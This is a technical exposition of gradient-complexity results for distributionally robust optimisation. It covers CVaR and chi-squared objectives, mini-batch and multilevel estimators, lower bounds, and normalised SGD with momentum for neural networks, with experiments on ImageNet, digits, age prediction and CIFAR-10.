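Levy and colleagues designed algorithms for convex losses that use random samples and need a number of gradient evaluations that doesn't depend on the number of examples $N$ or the number of parameters. Their guarantees cover CVaR, chi-squared balls and chi-squared penalties. All losses lie between 0 and $B$. As before, $G$ is the maximum slope of the losses and $R$ is the width of the parameter region.

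### Stochastic steps on the dual form

SGD on the dual form is unstable when the radius is a hard constraint, but it works for CVaR and divergence penalties, where $\eta$ is the only multiplier to learn. Each step draws one example and updates $\theta$ and $\eta$ together. For CVaR, the gradient of the example's loss is multiplied by $1/\alpha$ if the loss exceeds $\eta$ and by zero otherwise.

Several groups had used this method, but Levy and colleagues could find no direct statement of its complexity and derived one. For CVaR it needs order

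$$\frac{(GR)^2+B^2}{\alpha^2\epsilon^2}$$

gradients. For the chi-squared penalty, $1+B^2/\lambda^2$ replaces $1/\alpha^2$.

The square on $\alpha$ comes from steps where $\eta$ is wrong. At the correct $\eta$, only a fraction $\alpha$ of the draws contribute a nonzero gradient, each of size at most $G/\alpha$, so the mean squared gradient is at most $G^2/\alpha$. If $\eta$ is too low, nearly every draw contributes and the mean square can reach $G^2/\alpha^2$. At $\alpha=0.01$ the two bounds differ by a factor of 100. Computing $\eta$ again from a batch at every step avoids this problem but introduces a bias.

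### Why a batch underestimates the worst case

The mini-batch method uses the worst-case weights within each batch, like the growing-batch algorithm described earlier, but keeps the batch size fixed at $n$. For CVaR, this means using only the examples with the highest losses in each batch. Kawaguchi and Lu had earlier proposed this approach without linking it to CVaR.

On average, the batch gradient is the gradient of the mini-batch surrogate

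$$\bar L_n(\theta)=\mathbb E\big[\text{worst-case loss within a random batch of } n \text{ examples}\big].$$

SGD therefore minimises the surrogate, which is never above the true worst-case loss. As with a training sample, this is because each batch gets its own multipliers, so the minimum over multipliers is taken inside the expectation.

In the ten-example data, the first model has a loss of 2.0 on the tenth example and 0.2 on the others, so its CVaR at level 0.1 is 2.0. Suppose we draw batches of ten with replacement, and let $K$ be the number of times the tenth example appears in a batch. With $\eta$ fixed at 0.2, the dual expression for a batch is $0.2+1.8K$. Since $K$ averages 1, this expression averages 2.0, which equals the CVaR on the full data.

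Fitting $\eta$ to each batch lowers the average value to 1.37, because high values no longer offset the low ones. About 35% of batches have $K=0$ and a value of 0.2. About 26% have $K\ge2$. The fixed $\eta$ would give these batches a value of 3.8 or more, but fitting raises $\eta$ to 2.0, which reduces the value to 2.0.

| Objective, first model | All ten examples | Batches of 10 | Batches of 100 |
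|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR, level 0.1 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 1.79 |
| Chi-squared, radius 4.5 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 1.88 |
| Chi-squared, radius 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Chi-squared penalty, $\lambda=0.54$ | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.65 |

At the other extreme, the adversary has nothing to reweight in a batch of one, so the surrogate is the ordinary mean loss, 0.38, and the method becomes ERM.

### How fast the bias shrinks

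Levy and colleagues bound the difference between the true worst-case loss and the surrogate for every model at once. Up to constants, the bounds are:

| Objective | Bias at most | Batch size for a bias of $\epsilon$ |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR at level $\alpha$ | $B/\sqrt{\alpha n}$ | $B^2/(\alpha\epsilon^2)$ |
| Chi-squared radius $\rho$ | $B\sqrt{(1+\rho)\log n/n}$ | $(1+\rho)B^2/\epsilon^2$, times a logarithm |
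| Chi-squared penalty $\lambda$ | $B^2/(\lambda n)$ | $B^2/(\lambda\epsilon)$ |

If the bias is at most $\epsilon/2$ everywhere, a model within $\epsilon/2$ of the surrogate's minimum is within $\epsilon$ of the true one.

The CVaR rate comes from random variation in the number of hard examples in a batch. A batch of $n$ examples contains on average about $\alpha n$ from the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the data, and this number varies by about $\sqrt{\alpha n}$, so the relative error is about $1/\sqrt{\alpha n}$. The proof's constant of 3 is loose. For the ten-example data and batches of 100, the bound is 1.71 and the actual bias is 0.21. No general bound can have a better rate, because Levy and colleagues show that the rate is exact when losses take two values and the higher one has probability $\alpha$, as in this example.

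The worst case over a chi-squared ball is a mixture of CVaRs, so the bias is at most the same mixture of the CVaR biases. The limit on the divergence keeps the mixture from giving much weight to the tiny values of $\alpha$ that would make the bias large.

For Cressie–Read divergences with $k$ between 1 and 2, the bias falls as $n^{-(k-1)/k}$, the same slow rate as for the amount of training data. *Large-Scale Non-convex Stochastic Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) uses bounds of this kind for non-convex problems, which is possible because each bound concerns one fixed model and does not require convexity.

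The penalised objective has a smaller bias because its dual is smooth in $\eta$. Fitting $\eta$ to a batch moves it by order $1/\sqrt n$ from its optimum, but near the minimum of a smooth function an error of that size changes the function's value only by order $1/n$. When the penalty is high enough that no weight reaches zero in any batch, the objective is the mean loss plus $\mathrm{Var}/(2\lambda)$. The variance within a batch averages $(n-1)/n$ times the true variance, so the bias is exactly $\mathrm{Var}/(2\lambda n)$.

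The bias for CVaR can also shrink at the $1/n$ rate if losses vary smoothly around the cut-off. The batch estimate still includes some examples from the wrong side of the cut-off, but their losses are close to those of the examples they replace. For losses spread evenly between 0 and 1, CVaR at level 0.1 is 0.95. Batches of 10 underestimate it by 0.041 on average, and batches of 100 by 0.0045.

If the whole loss distribution is smooth in this sense, with no large gaps between neighbouring losses, the $1/n$ bound holds for any divergence, including KL, and any radius. It even holds for the largest loss in the data, which in general requires algorithms to examine a large share of the examples. The assumption rules out the difficult case, where one example has a much higher loss than all the others. The ten-example data also violate the assumption because they have a gap of 1.8.

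### Noise in the batch gradient

Larger batches reduce the variance of the batch gradient as well as its bias. The variance is at most of order $G^2/(\alpha n)$ for CVaR and $G^2(1+B/\lambda)/n$ for the chi-squared penalty.

In their proof, Levy and colleagues replace one random example in the batch and bound how far the gradient can move. The replacement changes that example's weight and shifts the multiplier $\eta$, which moves all the other weights in the same direction. Because the weights sum to 1, the total movement of the others equals the change in the replaced example's weight. The gradient therefore moves by at most $2G$ times the larger of that example's old and new weights. An example's average squared weight is small when the divergence from uniform weights is small, and this gives the $1/n$ rate. For CVaR, which has a jump at the threshold, the argument applies to a version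 smoothed with a small KL penalty.

A hard radius has two multipliers, and the argument fails. Levy and colleagues construct data for which the noise does not shrink, however large the batch. The data contain three kinds of examples:

- Most examples have a loss of 0 and a gradient of $-G$.
- A share $1/(1+2\rho)$ has a loss of $1/(30n)$ and a gradient of $+G$.
- Rare examples have a loss of 1 and a gradient of $-G$, and are just common enough to appear in half of all batches.

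Suppose $\rho=4.5$ and a batch of 100 contains no rare example, but 10 examples have a loss of $1/3000$ and the other 90 have zero loss. The constrained adversary always uses its full radius, so it puts all the weight on those 10, and the batch gradient is $+G$. If a rare example with loss 1 replaces one of the zero-loss examples, the adversary gives it about 31% of the weight and spreads the rest almost evenly over the other 99, because the difference between 0 and $1/3000$ is negligible compared with 1. The gradient becomes about $-0.86G$. A penalised adversary with a moderate $\lambda$ would not react this way, because a loss difference of $1/3000$ is too small to justify moving much weight.

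The proof shows that the variance of the batch gradient is at least of order $\rho^2G^2/(1+\rho)^2$ for every batch size. The paper's main text states this as order $\rho$, which cannot hold for large $\rho$ because a batch gradient has norm at most $G$. The variance of a batch's worst-case loss, however, is at most $2(1+\rho)B^2/n$ even under a hard radius, and this bound shrinks as the batch size $n$ grows.

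Larger batches need not increase the total work when the variance falls as $1/n$. SGD takes order $(GR/\epsilon)^2$ steps, or 10,000 for $GR=1$ and $\epsilon=0.01$. Nesterov's accelerated method, which adds momentum from earlier steps, can reduce this to order $GR/\epsilon$, or 100, if the objective is smooth enough and the gradients are accurate enough. Each batch can then be about 100 times as large for the same total number of gradients.

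### The multilevel estimator

Without those favourable conditions, the mini-batch method is expensive. For CVaR at $\alpha=0.1$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, with $B=GR=1$ and constants ignored, it takes 10,000 steps with batches of 100,000. Multilevel Monte Carlo reduces the cost per step. It gives an estimate with the same average as the gradient from a batch of $n$, but usually draws far fewer examples. Levy and colleagues adapted a version by Jose Blanchet and Peter Glynn. With a smallest batch size $n_0$ and a largest batch size $n=2^m n_0$, each step proceeds as follows:

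1. Draw a random level $J$, equal to 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, and so on. The top level $m$ takes the remaining probability. Call the probability of the chosen level $p_J$.
2. Draw $2^Jn_0$ examples.
3. Compute the worst-case weights within the first $n_0$ examples alone, and call the resulting gradient $g_0$.
4. Compute the same kind of gradient within the whole batch ($g$), within its first half ($g'$) and within its second half ($g''$). Set $\Delta=g-\frac12(g'+g'')$.
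5. Return $g_0+\Delta/p_J$.

$\Delta$ measures how much the gradient changes, on average, when the batch size doubles. A correction at level 3 occurs in one step in eight, so the estimator multiplies it by eight. Averaged over many steps, each doubling from $n_0$ to $n$ contributes its full correction, and the intermediate terms cancel, leaving the average gradient for a batch of size $n$.

The procedure is easy to follow on the ten-example data if we use it to estimate the loss itself. For CVaR at level 0.1, batches of 10 examples give an average value of 1.37, batches of 20 give 1.54, batches of 40 give 1.67 and batches of 80 give 1.76. On average, the estimator starts from 1.37 and adds corrections of 0.17, 0.13, 0.10 and so on. With $n=10{,}240$ it averages 1.98.

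A step uses $n_0(1+\log_2(n/n_0))$ examples on average, which is 110 for $n_0=10$ and $n=10{,}240$. Half of all steps use 20 examples, a quarter use 40, and about one in 512 uses the full 10,240.

### Why the second moment stays under control

Multiplying a rare correction by a large factor could make the estimate very noisy. The estimate's second moment, its average squared length, determines how many steps SGD needs. At level $j$ the factor is about $2^j$ and the probability about $2^{-j}$, so that level contributes about $2^j$ times the average of $\|\Delta\|^2$ to the second moment. The total stays moderate only if $\|\Delta\|^2$ halves, on average, each time the batch doubles.

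For CVaR and the penalty, it does. Compare the weights of the first-half examples in the whole batch with half the weights they get when the adversary sees only the first half. Going from one to the other shifts the single multiplier $\eta$, so these weights all rise or all fall. Their total change is therefore the difference between 1/2 and the share of weight that the first half receives in the whole batch. Since the split into halves is random, this share is close to 1/2, and its squared distance from 1/2 averages at most order $1/(\alpha k)$ for a batch of $k$ under CVaR. Every level then adds about the same amount, and the second moment is at most of order

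$$G^2\Big(1+\frac{\log(n/n_0)}{\alpha n_0}\Big).$$

For the penalty, $B/\lambda$ replaces $1/\alpha$.

With $\alpha=0.1$, $n_0=10$ and ten levels, the explicit bound is $38G^2$, compared with at most $G^2$ for an ordinary batch gradient. By these bounds, the multilevel method may need 38 times as many steps, but each step uses 110 examples instead of 10,240, so total work falls only by a factor of 2.4. With twenty levels, the largest batch has about 10 million examples and total work falls by a factor of about 670. The method is therefore most useful when high accuracy would otherwise require very large batches.

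Halving the probabilities is essential. If they fell faster, the average batch size would stop growing with $n$, but the second moment would grow like a power of $n$. If they fell more slowly, the average batch size would grow like a power of $n$. Blanchet and Glynn could use a faster decline because they assumed smoother functions, for which $\|\Delta\|^2$ falls as $1/k^2$. *Stochastic Bias-Reduced Gradient Methods* (2021) describes the same "critical" probability in another multilevel estimator, where computation and variance both grow only logarithmically.

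*Convex Optimization Is Free When Accuracy Is Expensive* (2026) gives a general threshold for quantities that take order $\delta^{-\gamma}$ work to compute to accuracy $\delta$. If $\gamma<2$, randomising over levels removes the bias without increasing the order of the work. At $\gamma=2$ the work grows by a squared logarithmic factor, and above 2 it grows by a power of $1/\delta$. Batch gradients for CVaR have errors of order $1/\sqrt n$, so they fall at $\gamma=2$, and the guarantee of Levy and colleagues does contain a squared logarithm.

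Ghosh and Squillante (2020), in *Unbiased Gradient Estimation for Distributionally Robust Learning*, also combined multilevel randomisation with SGD and derived the range of level probabilities that balances computing time against variance. *Extracting Dual Solutions via Primal Optimizers* (2024) applies the estimator of Levy and colleagues to a modified CVaR-type objective. Their proof still applies because it requires only that the objective be penalised and that its worst-case weights have bounded chi-squared divergence.

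### Reaching a hard radius through the penalty

The multilevel estimator fails when the chi-squared radius is a hard constraint. On the same kind of data with rare examples, doubling a batch of any size can reverse the gradient, so $\|\Delta\|^2$ does not shrink as the batch grows. The second moment is therefore at least of order $(n/n_0)G^2$, which cancels the computation saved by using smaller batches.

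Levy and colleagues instead write the constrained objective as the minimum over $\lambda$ of the penalised objective plus $\lambda\rho$. They take stochastic steps in $\theta$ and $\lambda$ together, using multilevel estimates of both gradients. The gradient for $\lambda$ is $\rho$ minus the divergence of the worst-case weights, so $\lambda$ rises when the divergence exceeds $\rho$ and falls when it is below $\rho$.

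The search only needs to cover values of $\lambda$ between $\epsilon/(2\rho)$ and $B/\rho$. When $\lambda$ is above $B/\rho$, the penalty for a divergence of $\rho$ exceeds any possible gain in loss, so the adversary stays inside the ball and a lower $\lambda$ gives a better bound. If the best $\lambda$ is below $\epsilon/(2\rho)$, raising it to that value increases the objective by at most $\epsilon/2$. For $B=1$, $\rho=4.5$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, the range is about 0.0011 to 0.22.

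A single run over this range would have a bound of order $\epsilon^{-5}$, worse than the mini-batch method's $\epsilon^{-4}$, because the noise depends on the smallest $\lambda$ in the range and the distance to cover depends on the largest. Levy and colleagues therefore divide the range into intervals whose upper end is twice the lower end, and run the algorithm separately on each. Eight intervals are enough in the example. An interval around $\lambda$ takes order $1/(\lambda\epsilon^2)$ gradients, so the lowest interval, near $\epsilon/\rho$, takes the most and brings the total to order $\rho/\epsilon^3$. The last step is to estimate the objective for each resulting model and keep the best.

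This procedure matters mainly when someone needs a guarantee for a specific radius $\rho$. Since users rarely know the right $\rho$, Levy and colleagues suggest that tuning $\lambda$ directly on validation data often makes more sense.

### How many gradients each method needs

The following table gives the orders for convex losses, with $GR=B=1$ and logarithms omitted. The mini-batch row assumes nothing about smoothness.

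| Method | CVaR at level $\alpha$ | Chi-squared radius $\rho$ | Chi-squared penalty $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-batch subgradient | $N\epsilon^{-2}$ | $N\epsilon^{-2}$ | $N\epsilon^{-2}$ |
| Stochastic dual | $\alpha^{-2}\epsilon^{-2}$ | no guarantee | $\lambda^{-2}\epsilon^{-2}$ |
| Mini-batch | $\alpha^{-1}\epsilon^{-4}$ | $(1+\rho)\epsilon^{-4}$ | $\lambda^{-1}\epsilon^{-3}$ |
| Multilevel | $\alpha^{-1}\epsilon^{-2}$ | $\rho\,\epsilon^{-3}$ | $\lambda^{-1}\epsilon^{-2}$ |
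| Lower bound | $\alpha^{-1}\epsilon^{-2}$ | $\rho\,\epsilon^{-2}$ | $\lambda^{-1}\epsilon^{-2}$ |

At $\alpha=0.1$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, the CVaR column gives $10^{10}$ gradients for the full-batch method with a million examples, $10^9$ for mini-batches, $10^6$ for the stochastic dual method and $10^5$ for the multilevel method. Comparing the last two figures is misleading because the multilevel figure omits the bound's factor of $\log^2(B^2/(\alpha\epsilon^2))$, which is about 130 here. If the unspecified constants are all 1, the multilevel bound is lower than the stochastic dual bound only when $\alpha$ is less than about 0.002.

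For CVaR and the penalty, the lower bounds leave room to improve only logarithmic and constant factors. For CVaR, Levy and colleagues construct two populations that differ slightly in the probability of a high-loss event, which is close to $\alpha$ in both. The best model for one population performs poorly on the other. An algorithm must observe enough of these events to tell the populations apart, but they occur in only about a fraction $\alpha$ of draws. The argument holds even for models with a single parameter, and even if each draw reveals the example's loss for every possible model.

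The construction for the penalty uses a function known to be hard to minimise. Only examples that appear with probability $\lambda/(GR)$ give information about this function, and all other examples have the same constant loss. The penalised objective equals the hard function plus a constant, so the algorithm has to minimise the hard function, and it needs about $GR/\lambda$ draws to get each informative example. This construction requires many parameters.

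For a hard radius, the lower bound of Duchi and Namkoong is smaller than the upper bound by a factor of $1/\epsilon$, which is 100 at $\epsilon=0.01$. Levy and colleagues point out that the upper bound cannot be optimal in low dimensions. A different approach is to take a sample large enough to represent the population, then apply a cutting-plane method, which repeatedly excludes regions that cannot contain the minimum. With $d$ parameters, this needs roughly $\rho^2d^2/\epsilon^2$ gradients.

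The gap appears to remain open. In 2022, Carmon and Hausler still listed $\rho/\epsilon^3$ as the rate of the multilevel approach. The bounds for their own ball-oracle method and for DRAGO, a later algorithm by Mehta and colleagues, both grow with $N$. Ignoring logarithmic factors, at $\rho=4.5$ and $\epsilon=0.01$ the ball-oracle bound is smaller than the multilevel bound when there are fewer than about 200,000 examples.

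Qi, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Stochastic Constrained DRO with a Complexity Independent of Sample Size*, obtain a complexity of order $\epsilon^{-2}$ for smooth convex losses with a KL ball. They rewrite the objective as a function of $\lambda$ and the average of $e^{\ell_i/\lambda}$, and track that average with small batches of constant size. Their result does not settle the chi-squared question, and they add a fixed KL penalty $\lambda_0$ to the hard radius to keep $\lambda$ away from zero. Setting $\lambda_0=\epsilon/\rho$ brings this objective within $\epsilon$ of the one without the penalty, but $e^{\ell_i/\lambda}$ can then be as large as $e^{\rho B/\epsilon}$. Li's sample sizes for KL grow exponentially in the same quantity, so the constants behind $\epsilon^{-2}$ may be enormous in that case. Qi and colleagues also credit Levy and colleagues with order $\epsilon^{-2}$ for a chi-squared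 radius, but Levy and colleagues' theorem gives $\rho/\epsilon^3$.

### Speed on digits and ImageNet

Levy and colleagues tested the algorithms on two image-classification problems. One used 60,000 handwritten digits and 600 typed ones. The other used ImageNet, with 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, and was to their knowledge the largest DRO problem anyone had solved by 2020. In both, a pretrained neural network turned the images into features, and DRO trained only a linear classifier on those features, so the losses were convex.

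The table shows how many passes over the data each method needed to come within 2% of the best training objective. One pass means $N$ single-example gradients.

| Data | Objective | Best mini-batch | Full batch | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | CVaR, level 0.02 | 115 | 1,035 | 9.0 |
| Digits | Chi-squared, radius 1 | 60 | 570 | 9.5 |
| Digits | Chi-squared penalty, 0.05 | 104 | 1,680 | 16.2 |
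| ImageNet | CVaR, level 0.1 | 9 | 245 | 27 |
| ImageNet | Chi-squared, radius 1 | 5 | 160 | 32 |
| ImageNet | Chi-squared penalty, 0.4 | 5 | 180 | 36 |

Running time also depends on the batch size, because processors handle large batches more efficiently. For the penalised objective on ImageNet, training with batches of 5,000 took 16.5 minutes on four processors, and the full-batch method took 380 minutes. Training with batches of 10 needed only 7 passes over the data but took 850 minutes.

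Batch sizes from 50 to 5,000 usually needed a similar number of passes over the data. The best step size grew in proportion to the batch size over this range, as expected if the variance falls as $1/n$. Beyond 5,000, the step size could not keep growing at that rate, and the extra examples were partly wasted. On ImageNet, the penalised objective took 5 passes with batches of 5,000 and 22 with batches of 50,000.

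The bias did much less harm than the bounds suggest. On ImageNet, even batches of 10 came within 2% of the optimum for all three objectives. On digits, batches of 10 did not come within 2% for the penalised objective. The bias was generally small for batches larger than 10, but the main exception was the chi-squared ball on digits, where batches of 50 still did not come within 2%.

Levy and colleagues found that minimising the surrogate gave nearly the best model for the true objective, even though the surrogate was no closer to that objective than the theory predicts. At the trained models, the difference between the two objectives was large for small batches and fell roughly as $1/n$, except for the chi-squared ball on digits. They suggest that the bias may be almost the same for all models near the optimum, in which case it lowers the objective without changing which model minimises it,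 but they did not test this.

The ten-example data show that a large bias can leave the choice of model unchanged. With batches of two, the surrogate for CVaR at level 0.1 is 0.54 for the first model and 0.46 for the second, while the true values are 2.0 and 0.7. The surrogate is far too low for the first model, but it is still lower for the second, so minimizing it selects the second model, whereas ERM would choose the first.

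The multilevel method, with $n_0=10$, was slower in practice despite its better guarantee. It did not come within 2% of the optimum for the penalised objective in 30 passes over ImageNet or 300 over the digits. In theory, it gains by removing the bias without large batches, but the bias hardly mattered here, and the method's occasional large corrections made the gradients noisier. Its guarantee is better only in the worst case. When losses are smooth and the bias falls quickly, as it mostly did in these experiments, the mini-batch method has the same optimal rate for CVaR and the penalised objective.

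On the digits data, the stochastic dual method matched mini-batches of 500 for small ambiguity sets. It fell further behind as $\alpha$ dropped from 0.02 to 0.0002 and $\lambda$ from 0.05 to 0.0005, which is consistent with its squared dependence on $1/\alpha$ and $1/\lambda$.

The game-based method was faster than mini-batches on digits but much slower on ImageNet. The factor $N$ in its bound stands for a sum of squared losses over the data, which becomes small once the model classifies most examples confidently. Fewer than 100 training digits remained misclassified, compared with more than 100,000 ImageNet photographs.

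## Convergence when the model is a neural network

The convex guarantees no longer apply when training adjusts every layer of a neural network. Finding the global minimum of a general non-convex function is computationally intractable, so theorists instead prove convergence to an approximate stationary point, where the objective is nearly flat.

Most of this work concerns the penalised objective, which is the minimum of the dual form over $\eta$:

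$$\Psi(\theta)=\min_\eta F(\theta,\eta),\qquad F(\theta,\eta)=\eta+\lambda\,\mathbb E_P\Big[f^*\Big(\frac{\ell(\theta;Z)-\eta}{\lambda}\Big)\Big].$$

A model is $\epsilon$-stationary if $\|\nabla\Psi(\theta)\|\le\epsilon$. Such a model may be at a local minimum or at a saddle point, where the loss still falls in some directions. Here $\epsilon$ bounds the size of the gradient instead of the gap in loss, so these rates are not comparable with the convex ones.

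The standard analysis of SGD assumes that the objective is smooth, meaning that its gradient changes at a rate of at most some constant $L$, and that the gradient noise has variance at most a constant $V$. A step of size $\gamma$ then lowers the objective by about $\gamma\|\nabla\|^2-\frac12L\gamma^2V$ on average. While the gradient exceeds $\epsilon$, a step size of $\epsilon^2/(LV)$ gives a decrease of at least about $\frac12\epsilon^4/(LV)$. If the objective starts at a height $\Delta$ above its minimum, there can be at most about $2\Delta LV/\epsilon^4$ such steps. This $\epsilon^{-4}$ rate is the best possible for general smooth non-convex problems, but it depends on $L$ and $V$ being finite.

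### How a well-behaved loss becomes a quartic

Jin and colleagues give an example where both constants are finite for the loss but infinite for the dual form. The model has one parameter $x$, and the loss is

$$\ell(x;\xi)=x^2\Big(1+\frac{\xi}{x^2+1}\Big)^2,$$

where $\xi$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. This is roughly $x^2$ with a little noise. Its gradient changes at a rate of at most 8, the variance of the loss is at most 4, and the variance of its gradient goes to zero for large $x$.

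With the chi-squared penalty, $\lambda=1$ and $\eta$ fixed at zero, the dual form is the average of $\frac12\big((\ell+1)^2-1\big)$, which grows like $\frac12x^4$. For large $x$, the gradient for a single draw is approximately $2x^3+4x\xi+2x$, so the noise variance is about $16x^2$. Jin and colleagues use the mismatched conjugate described earlier, which changes these constants but not the growth rates.

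| $x$ | Mean gradient | Standard deviation of the gradient | Curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 4.25 | 7.4 |
| 10 | 2,020 | 40 | 602 |
| 100 | 2,000,200 | 400 | 60,002 |

Plain gradient descent with a step size of 0.05 diverges on this function when started from $x=10$. The first step goes to about $-91$ and the second to about 75,000. A smaller step size would prevent this, but no single step size works for every starting point. In the table, noise and curvature both grow more slowly than the gradient, which provides the basis for a solution.

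The loss in this example violates one of Jin and colleagues' assumptions, because its slope is unbounded. The problem also occurs when the slope is bounded. For positive $x$, the loss $2x+\sin x$ has a slope of at most 3 and a curvature of at most 1, but the curvature of the dual form at $\eta=0$ reaches about $2x$.

The explosion comes from a wrong value of $\eta$. At $x=10$ and $\eta=0$, the average likelihood ratio is 101 instead of 1, and the dual form is about 5,100. At the best $\eta$, which is about 101, the dual form is 101.5. For $|x|\ge1$, its minimum over $\eta$ is $\frac12$ less than the larger of the two losses, which is roughly quadratic in $x$. Computing the best $\eta$ exactly takes a pass over all the losses, so the algorithms in this section learn $\eta$ along with the model and have to handle bad values during training.

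### Two bounds that grow with the gradient

Jin and colleagues assume that each example's loss has slope at most $G$ and a gradient that changes at a rate of at most $L$. The losses may be unbounded, as long as their variance at any fixed model is at most $\sigma^2$. The derivative of the conjugate $f^*$ must also change at a rate of at most $M$. Chi-squared meets this condition with $M=1$, but KL does not, because its conjugate is exponential.

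Let $w$ stand for the model parameters together with $\eta/G$, a rescaling that puts $\eta$ on the same scale as the parameters. The first bound concerns noise. For a single random example $Z$,

$$\mathbb E\,\|\nabla F(w;Z)-\nabla F(w)\|^2\;\le\;8\|\nabla F(w)\|^2+8G^2+\frac{11\,G^2M^2\sigma^2}{\lambda^2}.$$

The second bound concerns curvature:

$$\|\nabla F(w)-\nabla F(w')\|\;\le\;\Big(K+\frac LG\|\nabla F(w)\|\Big)\|w-w'\|,\qquad K=L+\frac{2G^2M}{\lambda}.$$

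The second inequality is ordinary smoothness with an added term in $\|\nabla F(w)\|$. This condition is called generalised smoothness, and it lets the function curve sharply, but only where it is also steep.

The extra term appears because the average likelihood ratio can exceed 1. The gradient with respect to $\theta$ is the average of $r\nabla\ell$, where $r$ is the likelihood ratio that the current $\eta$ implies. As the model changes, $\nabla\ell$ changes at a rate of at most $L$, so this part of the curvature is at most $L$ times the average ratio. The gradient with respect to the rescaled $\eta$ is $G$ times the difference between 1 and the average ratio. The average ratio is therefore at most $1+\|\nabla F\|/G$, and multiplying by $L$ gives $L+\frac LG\|\nabla F\|$. The terms in $1/\lambda$ arise because the ratios also change with the losses, at a rate of at most $M/\lambda$.

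Jin and colleagues prove that if $\|\nabla F(w)\|\le\epsilon/\sqrt2$, the model is $\epsilon$-stationary for the original objective $\Psi$, even if $\eta$ is not exactly optimal.

### Normalised steps, momentum and small batches

The algorithm that Jin and colleagues analyse is normalised SGD with momentum. Ashok Cutkosky and Harsh Mehta had studied it for ordinary smooth functions, and Jin and colleagues add mini-batches. Each iteration has three steps:

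1. Draw a batch of $S$ examples and compute the average gradient $g_t$ of the dual form.
2. Update a running average of the gradients, $m_t=\beta m_{t-1}+(1-\beta)g_t$.
3. Move a fixed distance $\gamma$ against that average, $w_t=w_{t-1}-\gamma\,m_t/\|m_t\|$.

Normalisation, in the third step, handles the unbounded curvature. A step of length $\gamma$ in the direction of steepest descent reduces $F$ by about $\gamma\|\nabla F\|$, minus a curvature term of at most $\frac12\gamma^2\big(K+\frac LG\|\nabla F\|\big)$. If $\gamma$ is below $G/L$, the part of the curvature term that grows with the gradient is less than half of $\gamma\|\nabla F\|$, however large the gradient is. In plain SGD, the step length grows with the gradient, so the curvature term can grow like $\|\nabla F\|^3$ while the first-order decrease grows only like $\|\nabla F\|^2$. On the quartic, a normalised step of 0.05 from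 $x=10$ goes to 9.95 instead of $-91$.

Normalising a noisy gradient creates a new problem because it discards the gradient's size. Suppose three quarters of the examples have a gradient of $-1$ and one quarter have a gradient of $+7$. The mean is $+1$, so the parameter should decrease. But if the algorithm normalises one example's gradient at a time, three quarters of its steps increase the parameter.

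Momentum reduces this problem by averaging the gradients before normalising. With $\beta=0.9$, the running average $m_t$ has about one nineteenth of the variance of a single gradient if the noise is independent. The proof shows that a step makes progress whenever the error in $m_t$ is less than half the size of the true gradient. Averaging also introduces error because the older gradients were computed at earlier parameters. Normalisation keeps this error small because each step moves the parameters only a distance $\gamma$.

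The mini-batches reduce the part of the noise that grows with the gradient. The first bound allows this part to have a variance of up to $8\|\nabla F\|^2$, so the error could exceed half the gradient norm however small the gradient is. A batch whose size doesn't depend on $\epsilon$ is enough to reduce this noise to a small fraction of the gradient norm.

Together, these steps give a gradient complexity of order

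$$G^2\Big(\frac{M^2\sigma^2}{\lambda^2}+1\Big)\Big(\frac{MG^2}{\lambda}+L\Big)\frac{\Delta}{\epsilon^4}.$$

The bound has the same order in $\epsilon$ as for ordinary smooth problems. When $\epsilon$ is small enough, the bound does not depend on the coefficients of the terms that grow with the gradient.

When the penalty $\lambda$ is small, the bound grows like $\lambda^{-3}$, so halving $\lambda$ multiplies the bound by eight. If all the other constants are 1, the factor in front of $\epsilon^{-4}$ is 4 at $\lambda=1$, about 1,100 at $\lambda=0.1$ and about a million at $\lambda=0.01$. Jin and colleagues suggest that better dependence on $\lambda$ and $G$ may be possible.

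### Why plain SGD is enough for smoothed CVaR

The conjugate for CVaR has a kink at zero, so the result above does not cover it. Jin and colleagues replace it with a smooth approximation:

$$f^*(s)=\frac1\alpha\log\big(1-\alpha+\alpha e^s\big),\qquad r=\frac{e^s}{1-\alpha+\alpha e^s},\qquad s=\frac{\ell-\eta}{\lambda}.$$

The likelihood ratio now rises along an S-shaped curve as the loss increases, instead of jumping from 0 to the CVaR limit of $1/\alpha$. At $\alpha=0.02$, the limit is 50. An example whose loss equals $\eta$ has a ratio of 1, and one whose loss is $3.9\lambda$ higher has a ratio of 25.

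The limit on the ratio holds for every value of $\eta$, including bad ones. It prevents the explosion in the quartic example, where the average ratio reached 101 at $x=10$ and kept growing with $x$. The mean squared length of a single-example gradient is at most $2G^2/\alpha^2$, and the dual form is smooth in the ordinary sense, with constant $L/\alpha+G^2/(2\lambda\alpha)$. Plain SGD then reaches an $\epsilon$-stationary point with order

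$$\frac{G^2(G^2+\lambda L)\Delta}{\alpha^3\lambda\,\epsilon^4}$$

gradients. An earlier smoothed version of CVaR, by Tasuku Soma and Yuichi Yoshida, had a rate of $\epsilon^{-6}$.

As $\lambda$ goes to zero, the solution approaches that of CVaR, and the bound grows only like $1/\lambda$. At a positive $\lambda$, the smoothed objective is below CVaR by at most $\lambda$ times the largest divergence that the cap allows. For $\alpha=0.02$ this divergence is about 4.9, so $\lambda=0.1$ lowers the objective by at most 0.49. The bound grows faster as $\alpha$ shrinks, because it scales like $\alpha^{-3}$, which is 125,000 at $\alpha=0.02$.

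### Experiments with ResNet-18

Jin and colleagues tested both ideas on ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer network for images. One task was to predict a person's age from a photograph, using more than 160,000 faces of people aged 15 to 75, two thirds of them between 18 and 30. The other was to classify CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, after removing images to leave between 1,425 and 4,985 training examples per class. They set the penalty to 0.1 throughout and chose the learning rate that minimised the objective fastest for each algorithm.

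For chi-squared DRO on the age data, normalised SGD with momentum converged after 25 passes over the data, while plain SGD had not converged after 100. Training directly on CVaR produced a loss curve with many spikes. Training on the smoothed version gave a much steadier curve and a clearly lower final loss, even when Jin and colleagues measured both models by the original CVaR.

Normalised SGD with momentum, the faster optimiser, also produced a more accurate classifier than SGD with momentum but without normalisation. On the class with the fewest training images, which also had the lowest accuracy, it reached 49.8%, compared with 44.8% without normalisation. Accuracy was higher in all ten classes, and the average rose from 70.6% to 73.5%.

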